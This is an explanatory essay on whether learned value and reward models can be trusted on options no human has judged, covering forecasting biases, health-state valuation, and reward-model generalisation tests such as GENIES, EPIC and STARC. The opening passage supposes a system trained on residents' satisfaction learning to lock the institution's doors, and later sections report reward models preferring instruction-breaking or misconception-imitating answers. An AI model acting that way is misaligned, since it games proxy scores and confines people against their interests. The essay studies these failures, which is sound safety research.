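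Adaptation makes it hard to judge the institution by its residents' satisfaction. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people who had a reversible bowel operation were less satisfied with their lives than people who had an irreversible one. One explanation is that people adapt better to what they can't change. If so, locking the institution's doors might raise residents' satisfaction ratings, and a system trained on those ratings could learn to lock the doors.

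### Did people misread the question?

Part of the apparent error may come from how researchers ask the question. Suppose a researcher tells you to imagine that your candidate has lost an election, then asks how happy you will be in general. You may think the question is about how you will feel when you think about the loss. After the election, the researcher asks how happy you are in general, without mentioning the loss. Your two answers can differ even if you predicted your feelings about the loss perfectly. This is different from focalism, in which you understand the question but predict your happiness incorrectly.

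Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, tested this with 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 American presidential election. Before the vote, students gave much the same forecasts whether they were asked about their happiness in general or about the result. Afterwards, the wording made a large difference. John McCain's supporters who were asked about their happiness in general were 1.44 standard deviations happier than predicted. Those asked how they felt about Barack Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as predicted, differing by only 0.05 standard deviations. In a separate group, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election.

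The correlation between students' forecasts and their later feelings was 0.89 when they reported how they felt about the election result, but only 0.30 when they reported their happiness in general. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because it combines both candidates' supporters, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's supporters would be.

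Levine and colleagues then tried to make the general question clearer. They asked some students how they would feel about an exam grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then how happy they would be in general. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the extra questions reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale. Misreading therefore seems to explain much of the error but not all of it. The extra questions might also have reminded students that a grade is only one part of life, which would have reduced focalism too. Levine and colleagues later reported new analyses that they say rule out focalism as the explanation.

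They also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. People had overestimated their reactions by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about their general happiness after a delay. The overestimate was 0.37 for questions about the event itself after a delay, 0.16 for immediate questions about general happiness, and about zero for immediate questions about the event.

Wilson and Gilbert disputed this analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that it left out contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some results and mixed conditions designed to have opposite effects. By their calculation, people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself, by 0.53 standard deviations after a delay and 0.50 immediately, or 0.35 without the most controversial studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact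 Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies one at a time without a consistent rule, and that the overestimate was largest for delayed questions about general happiness whichever studies one excluded.

The two sides also disagreed about whether two minutes counts as a delay, so Levine and colleagues ran an experiment. People who had read only a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the whole article would make them feel, and their average was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among others who read the whole article, the average was 4.33 for those who rated their feelings immediately, 3.41 for those who first answered questions about the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. Even a brief distraction seems to weaken a feeling considerably, so studies that allow a distraction before measuring the feeling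 can make accurate forecasts look wrong.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much events will change their general happiness. General happiness is also more relevant to judging a way of life, since people seldom think about their way of life during the day. Developers could at least ask about it directly, for example by asking how a resident would feel on an ordinary Tuesday in the fifth year. But they would also need to ask how residents would feel when they did think about having no choices, because those feelings can be accurate and important even if they are rare.

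### Are people better at predicting ordinary events?

Later studies don't always find an overestimate. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to choose an event in their own lives that was almost certain to happen four weeks later, such as signing for a new home or having dinner with a mother-in-law. Participants predicted how they would feel about it on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and researchers phoned them within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt. The average forecast was 6.99 and the average report was 7.49. The gap was larger for unpleasant events, which felt less bad than people had predicted. For pleasant events, people slightly underestimated how good they would feel.

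The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?* describes two 2026 studies by Moeck and colleagues in which people predicted fairly well how ordinary days and everyday unpleasant events would feel. Their errors were smaller than those people make about major events. A move to the institution would be a major event, so these results offer little reassurance that people could predict how it would feel.

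Inexperience may not explain why people are bad at predicting how major events will make them feel. Christophe and Hansenne cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity with an event made no difference to accuracy. One possible reason is that people also misremember how they felt. In research that the Happier Lives Institute cites, kidney transplant patients later recalled their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had rated it at the time.

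### Why the right order is not enough

Raters in a preference comparison only have to choose the better option, so it may not matter if they exaggerate. Christophe and Hansenne report that a 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling distinguished absolute accuracy, which is how close a forecast comes to the later feeling, from relative accuracy, which is how strongly forecasts and feelings correlate. Mathieu and Gosling found that people's absolute accuracy was poor but their relative accuracy was reasonably good. Even so, the average correlation, which Levine and colleagues give as 0.28 across 16 studies, is modest. Forecasts account for about 8 percent of the variation in later feelings.

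Even a perfect correlation between forecasts and outcomes would not guarantee good choices. Suppose two setbacks would lower a person's well-being by 1 and 4 points, but the person forecasts drops of 5 and 8. The person would correctly choose the smaller setback over the larger one. But suppose the choice were between the smaller setback for certain and an even chance of the larger one or nothing. Going by the forecasts, the person would take the gamble to lose an average of 4 points instead of 5, when it would actually lose them an average of 2 points instead of 1.

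| | Certain smaller setback | Average cost of the gamble | Apparently better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | The certain setback |
| Forecast costs | 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | The gamble |

The forecasts reverse the choice. A reward model trained only on comparisons between the two setbacks could not reveal the mistake, because the gap between them is 3 points either way. The mistake appears once there is a third outcome, in which nothing happens and the forecast loss is correctly zero. If the person had instead forecast double the loss for each setback, 2 and 8, the certain setback would still have looked better.

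In practice, people exaggerate some effects more than others. Across their first three studies, Gilbert and colleagues found a much larger error for bad events than for good ones. Suppose a reform has an even chance of adding 3 points to people's well-being or taking away 2, so that it adds half a point on average. If raters forecast the gain correctly but expect the loss to be 5, they will think the reform lowers well-being by a point on average and reject it. A value model fitted to their forecasts would be too cautious about new ways of life, even if the raters always knew which outcomes were better.

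### How bad is it to be ill?

Health services have to value health conditions that most people haven't experienced. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a weight that is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. The Happier Lives Institute criticises QALYs because their weights rely on people's intuitions about what an illness would feel like, and those intuitions often differ from patients' reports.

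| Comparison | Actual rating | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mood of dialysis patients (−2 to 2) | 0.7 | −0.4, by healthy people imagining dialysis |
| Mood of healthy people (−2 to 2) | 0.8 | 1.2, by dialysis patients imagining health |
| Happiness with a chronic illness, such as diabetes or asthma (1 to 9) | 5.9 | 3.9, by healthy people |
| Gain in quality of life a year after a kidney transplant (0 to 100) | 15 | 25, by the patients beforehand |

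Focalism and neglected adaptation could each explain why healthy people think illness is worse than patients say it is. But patients and healthy people may also use the scales differently. A patient who reports a good mood may mean good for someone on dialysis, so similar ratings could hide a real difference. The patients who feel worst may also be too ill to take part. Developers of a value model should trust the patients' ratings more if healthy people neglect adaptation, but those ratings may understate the harm if patients have lowered their standards.

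The dialysis patients' forecasts suggest that patients make mistakes too. They expected that, if they were healthy, they would be much happier than healthy people actually were, although most had presumably been healthy once. People can know from experience what an illness is like and still misjudge what life would be like without it.

Asking the public instead of patients can favour or harm the same patients, depending on the treatment. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. Curing someone for ten years then gains 5 QALYs by the public's weight but only 2 by the patients'. Keeping someone with the condition alive for ten more years gains 5 by the public's weight and 8 by the patients'. The public's pessimism therefore makes a cure look more valuable, but makes extending the lives of people who can't be cured look less worthwhile.

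People can also misjudge which conditions are harder to adapt to. The Institute cites research in which people expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. The opposite is more likely, because physical disabilities don't always demand attention, whereas depression directly affects a person's thoughts. The Institute, which argues for using measures of how people actually feel, concludes that donors and governments undervalue the treatment of mental illness.

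People value things other than happiness. A dialysis patient can be as cheerful as a healthy person and still want a transplant, to travel or to stop depending on a machine. So the patients' ratings can show that healthy people mispredict patients' moods, but not that healthy people overvalue health. Similarly, someone might correctly predict that they would be happy in the institution and still refuse to enter because they want to run their own life.

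### Asking someone who has been there

Asking someone who has had an experience can work better than imagining it, even when that person is a stranger. The football studies allow only a rough test of this because their surveys covered different games and days. The Virginia fans who had not first thought about their other activities overestimated the effect of a win by 1.57 points. A year later, other Virginia fans reported that their happiness a few days after a win was, on average, 0.04 points below its usual level. If the first group had used that average as their forecast, their error would have been 0.10 points.

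Strangers' reports avoid focalism because they come from people who are living with the event rather than picturing it. But averaging the reports can hide large differences, as when half the residents of an institution love it and half are miserable. The people reporting have also adapted to the experience, and they may have chosen it because they expected to like it.

Nobody can yet report on the institution. Researchers could interview people in monasteries, armies and nursing homes, who also have many decisions made for them. Each of these settings differs from the institution in some important way, so someone would still have to judge which reports apply to it. A small trial with volunteers would provide closer evidence, but someone would first have to decide that the trial was safe and that the volunteers could leave.

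### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't judge the value of some experiences before having them. Becoming a parent is a standard example. A person may be unable to know what parenthood is like without becoming a parent, so they can't value it by imagining it. Parenthood may also change what they care about, which raises the question of whether to judge it by their earlier or later values. On this view, even a rater free of every bias in the psychological studies could not work out what life in the institution would be worth to them.

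One answer to Paul is that people can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Someone who has never been on dialysis can read that patients' moods are close to those of healthy people. Paul's defenders can reply that an average doesn't show how a particular person would fare, and that choosing a life from statistics leaves out the person's own view of it. This reply seems stronger when someone is choosing their own life than when a government is choosing a policy for millions, because governments have to rely on averages anyway.

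A person may also know enough to decide without knowing everything, as when someone rejects torture without having experienced it. In less extreme cases, someone could assign probabilities to how good each option might be and choose the one with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. This turns Paul's problem into ordinary uncertainty, but the person needs evidence for the probabilities. Billions of parents can provide it for parenthood, but someone considering an unprecedented way of life may have only loose analogies.

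None of these answers settles which of a person's values should count when the experience changes them. Suppose a woman refuses to enter the institution because she values making her own decisions, but after a year inside she would no longer care about that and would be glad she had come. Both judgments would be sincere, and she might have correctly predicted before refusing that she would be content. A value model trained on her judgments before entry would give the institution a low score, while one trained on her judgments a year later would give it a high score.

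## How can extrapolation be tested when no human has judged the options?

Developers usually test a value model on held-out comparisons, counting how often it prefers the option people chose. This test can't cover the all-providing institution, because nobody has lived there, and people who have only read about it may judge it by how it was described or by a bad forecast of what living there would be like. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as how the model handles strange cases that people can judge, whether other models agree with it, and whether its scores contradict each other.

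### Training on the familiar, testing on the strange

Developers can train a reward model on ordinary cases and hold back their judgments about much stranger ones for testing. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 tests of this kind. In each, a reward model is trained on one set of instructions, then tested on picking the better of two responses to instructions from a different set. They compare the tests to wind tunnels, where engineers test aircraft parts before flight.

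Many of the results looked excellent. Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, judged answers about American history with 84 percent accuracy. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it got 75 percent right on much harder ones. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The reward models often failed other tests, which looked for specific mistakes. In a simplified example, an instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, even though such an answer would earn $100. In cases like this, reward models often preferred the response that broke the instruction. They also imitated human misconceptions, and favoured accurate answers when an instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better when the subject changed a lot, but on average they did no better on the tests for specific mistakes.

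The mistakes followed a pattern related to the probability a language model assigns to each response as text. Even before this training, a model can rank two responses by that probability. The trained reward model's choices matched that ranking in 70 percent of the test cases, but matched the correct answers in only 66 percent. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise the helpful, agreeable characters common in internet text, though they found only weak evidence for this.

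The model trained on programming could therefore have done well at history without learning the intended concept, since a preference for plausible text would also have worked. The failures were more informative because they pointed to particular wrong rules. Developers can add cases that exclude those rules, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

### When preferences move to new data

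More recent tests also weaken the supervision. In weak-to-strong training, a small model replaces the human raters and a larger model learns from its labels, to imitate people supervising a system that knows more than they do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the student. The teacher learned from half of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and labelled the other half for the student. The table shows how accurate each model was on HelpSteer3 and two other collections.

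| Reward model, trained only on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student with the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model with the original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student beat its teacher everywhere, but on Anthropic Helpful it was only slightly better than guessing. Training on the original labels raised its accuracy there to 61 percent, still well below the 72.6 percent that the same large model reached after training on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all of Le and colleagues' transfer tests, which also covered harmlessness and a second family of models, accuracy fell by an average of 5.22 percentage points on a new collection, even with the original labels. Using a weak teacher's labels lowered it by another 1.15 points. They cut that second loss to 0.23 points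 with a penalty that keeps the student's internal activity close to the base model's.

A model's accuracy can drop for reasons other than poor extrapolation. Preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, while those in Anthropic Helpful average 56. The collections were also labeled in different ways. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, come from GPT-4. If the people or models that labeled two collections would disagree about the same pair of answers, no reward model could match both. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. A cleaner test would have the same people judge both the familiar and the unfamiliar cases.

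Preferences also differ among people in the same dataset. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could rank responses correctly for users with different preferences. The best model picked the right response only 49.27 percent of the time.

Researchers have also tested whether models can generalize from easy problems to hard ones when the answers are known. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems improved results on large ones with nearly every training method. But in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the examples in six datasets by difficulty, and found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty.

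These experiments test harder cases more than unfamiliar ones. A long planning problem follows the same rules as a short one, while the institution is easy to understand but separates comfort from freedom, which usually go together. A closer test would remove from the training data every case in which comfort and freedom differ, then test the value model on prisons, boarding schools and life on a remote farm, all of which people can judge.

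### Searching for disagreement

Comparing two value models can reveal errors without any human verdicts. Suppose both models choose between the same pairs of options, each pair has a correct answer, and neither model declares a tie. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If d is the share of pairs on which they disagree and b is the share on which both are wrong, their error rates add up to

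e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

When two models disagree about which of two options is better, one of them is wrong, so the larger of their error rates is at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 30 percent of the pairs, at least one of them errs on 15 percent or more. If they never disagree, they make the same errors, and their shared error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Ensembles used in training also fail to reveal errors that all their members share.

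The true error can be much larger than this minimum. Separately pretrained reward models in *Helping or Herding?* disagreed on 22 percent of choices between two summaries, so at least one model in each pair was wrong on 11 percent or more of the choices. On held-out human comparisons, such models were wrong about 29 percent of the time. The minimum does not apply where there is no correct answer. If a woman's verdict on the institution depends on which comparison she thinks of first, two models can disagree about it without either being wrong.

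Randomly chosen comparisons may contain few sharp disagreements, so Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for them. They took 1,000 prompts, had language models write five answers to each, and scored the answers with ten reward models. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every pair of reward models A and B, they then looked for the two answers to a prompt with the highest value of

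|(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|

where A₁ is reward model A's score for answer 1, and so on. If A scores the answers 0.9 and 0.2 and B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the value is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Ten comparisons for each of the 45 pairs of reward models made 450, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better answer in each. Judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 comparisons.

Claude agreed with the highest-ranked reward model 91.6 percent of the time and with the lowest-ranked 24.9 percent. The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, where the lowest-ranked model had done much better. The new ranking hardly changed when Luo and colleagues repeated the process with different prompts and answers.

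The ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50 percent, as expected if the two reward models being compared nearly always chose opposite answers, so that Claude agreed with one and not the other. A rate of 24.9 percent therefore means that Claude usually agreed with the other model when the two sharply disagreed, not that the reward model is usually wrong. The search would not find a mistake that all ten reward models made.

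Using Claude as the judge is a weakness. Three researchers also judged 200 of the comparisons, and Claude agreed with their majority verdict 94.5 percent of the time. That is good evidence that Claude can judge ordinary chatbot answers, but nobody could check its verdict on the institution in the same way. Two other language models agreed with Claude on 95 and 96 percent of the 200 comparisons, but they may share its errors.

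Even on ordinary answers, it can be unclear whether the judge or the reward model is biased. When someone asked what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, one reward model preferred the shorter of two answers, while Claude, the judge, preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues call this a length bias in the reward model. But both answers explain that lemmings don't jump in groups, so Claude may have been the biased one.

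When no human has judged the options, developers can search for those on which a system's value models disagree. They can use these disagreements to choose questions for raters, and if the raters can't answer, the system can avoid acting on the options in dispute.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Counting disagreements leaves out how large they are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that takes size into account. It ignores potential shaping and differences of scale, which don't change which behaviour is best. To remove the shaping, it replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

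R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Suppose shaping subtracts 10 from every step that starts in the café. This lowers both R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by 10 when s is the café, and because the second has a minus sign, the changes cancel. The other two terms do the same for the state the step leads to and for any constant.

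EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 if the functions rise and fall together, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

The distance between the same two models can depend heavily on the chosen distribution. We can apply the last formula to the value models c and f from the comfort example, which involve no shaping. If the distribution contains only two familiar lives, one with c = f = 5 and the other with c = f = 8, the distance is 0. It is 0.31 if the institution makes up 1 percent of the distribution and the two familiar lives share the rest equally, and 0.87 if all three are equally common.

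Gleave and colleagues showed the same problem in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward function called Mirage that matches the true reward function everywhere except near a state behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They compared Mirage with a reward function learned from preference comparisons.

| | Learned from comparisons | Mirage |
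|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true reward, on random movements | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Distance on an expert's movements | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| Distance on a mixture of the two | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| True return of agents trained on it (−5.19 with the true reward) | −5.57 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked more accurate than the learned function until the mixture of movements included some behind the wall. Researchers found the flaw because they knew where it was and what the true reward was.

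Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a system can lose by optimising the wrong reward function. The limit is proportional to the distance multiplied by K, the largest ratio of a transition's frequency in the best behaviour under either function to its frequency in the chosen distribution. If the system relies on a transition that makes up only a millionth of the distribution, K could be as high as a million. If the transition is missing from the distribution, the proof gives no limit.

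*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later family of distances that also ignores S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between possible results of an action. These distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, but they depend on how likely each result is in the environment. When the job posting was equally likely to send people to either town, the rewards (1, 1) and (11, −9) had a STARC distance of 0. The distance must be recalculated once everyone goes to the second town, and the probabilities may be unknown for a new way of life.

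EPIC doesn't need transition probabilities, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's adjustment for shaping uses scores for transitions outside the training data, where learned reward functions are inaccurate. Those inaccurate scores affect the comparison on familiar transitions too.

Outside experiments, developers don't have the true reward, so they can't measure how far a reward model is from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, and placing more trust in large clusters of similar ones. This makes sense if the methods tend to make different mistakes. But repeated runs of the learning program from the comfort example would also form a large cluster, because they share a setup.

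### Checking for contradictions

Researchers can also check a single value model's scores for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the true value of any option. Suppose the model scores the institution at 8 given one description and at 3 given a paraphrase. The institution has the same value either way, so at least one of the scores is wrong by 2.5 or more.

Another check is whether a value model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A model that gives each option a single fixed score always passes, because numbers can't form a cycle, but a model that compares two options at a time can fail. Researchers can also ask for the best option and the worst option, and see whether the same option ranks first for both questions. Exhaustive token search would allow this check across every one-token answer.

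A stronger check might require that adding freedom to a life, with everything else the same, never lowers its score. This assumes that more freedom never makes a life worse. If freedom interacts with other features of a life, a value model could fail the check even though its scores are correct.

Consistency checks can expose an unreliable value model, but they cannot show which of several consistent models is correct. For example, the models c, f and 2c − f are each internally consistent, but they score the institution at 10, 0 and 20. The checks may also penalise a model that predicts people's verdicts perfectly, because people sometimes judge the same future differently when it is described differently, and the model would reproduce that inconsistency.

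### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to look for the intended concept in a network's internal activity. Clymer and colleagues tested Mass Mean Shift, which finds the difference between the average activity for good responses and for bad ones, then rates a new response by how closely its activity points in that direction. On held-out cases like those in training, it was 86 percent accurate, compared with 94 percent for standard fine-tuning. But on the 15 hardest tests, Mass Mean Shift generalised better. It improved on the untrained model's ranking by 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for fine-tuning and a rough maximum of 48 percent. Someone choosing between the methods by their accuracy on the held-out cases would therefore have picked the one that generalised worse.

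Mass Mean Shift still performed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 tests. A direction that separates good cases from bad ones can represent any feature that differs between them. If comfort and freedom occur together in the examples, looking at the network's activity won't show which of the two the direction represents.

Inspection may be better at showing whether a score takes something into account at all. Researchers could use descriptions of prisons and hospitals to find the activity that represents confinement, then check whether it appears when the model processes a description of the institution. They could also suppress that activity and see whether the score changes. If the score stays the same, confinement may not affect it, though the model could also represent confinement in another way. If the score rises, confinement was lowering it, but researchers would still have to decide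 how much weight confinement should have.

### Waiting for people to try it

People eventually try some new options, so developers could record a value model's score for an option before a trial and compare it with the participants' later verdicts. Past inventions allow a similar test without the wait. The first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, so the procedure would be new to a value model trained only on earlier text and judgments. Researchers could compare the model's score with what people think now that the procedure is common.

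If twenty trials in a row go well, a failure rate above 14 percent is unlikely, because a model that fails 14 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of twenty successes. But this applies only if the trials are a random sample of what the system will propose, and they probably wouldn't be, because developers would sensibly begin with safe, reversible options.

Later verdicts are also hard to interpret when the institution changes the person judging it, as with the woman who refuses it today and would be glad of it after a year. If the value model's judgment matches her later verdict, the model might have correctly predicted how the institution would change her without being right to recommend the change. And if residents lose the power to leave, their verdicts come too late to correct a mistake.

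### From cases people can judge to cases they can't

A value model that does well on every strange case people can judge may have learned what makes options good, or it may have learned what people approve of when they consider an option. These explanations predict different answers only where people judge incorrectly, so tests that use human verdicts as the answer key can't distinguish them, however strange the cases are. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could do well on all their tests by imitating human judgments, and that methods that work on those tests may not work for systems that exceed human abilities.

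The comparison with wind tunnels is weakest here. Engineers can apply results from a small model to a full-sized aircraft because they know which physical quantities must match. No comparable theory specifies what a test about history or puzzles must share with a new economy for success on the test to be good evidence about judgments of that economy.

Cases where most people are known to be wrong would provide better evidence. GENIES includes questions about popular misconceptions, and its reward models tended to imitate the misconceptions. If a newer model gave the right answers when its raters had believed the wrong ones, it would be doing more than predicting approval. Developers can create such cases by giving raters less information than the testers have, as when shoppers rated a chatbot before learning whether their purchase suited them.

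Accurate predictions of failure would help too. Across the 69 tests, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.90 with that of a 7-billion-parameter model and at 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter model. These correlations suggest that researchers could use small models to predict where larger ones will go wrong, at least when the difference in size is modest. Researchers could also make the test cases gradually stranger. If accuracy falls steadily as lives become less free, they should not expect it to recover at the institution.

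Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used to train a language model has to generalise well even in the worst case. Good average results are not enough when a system searches for high scores.

Testing against known mistakes also works less well for values than for facts. People might know everything about life in the institution and still disagree about whether it is good, which would leave no agreed answer to test the score against. Researchers could still check whether the value model predicts this disagreement or, like the three models in the comfort example, predicts with near certainty that people will choose one way.
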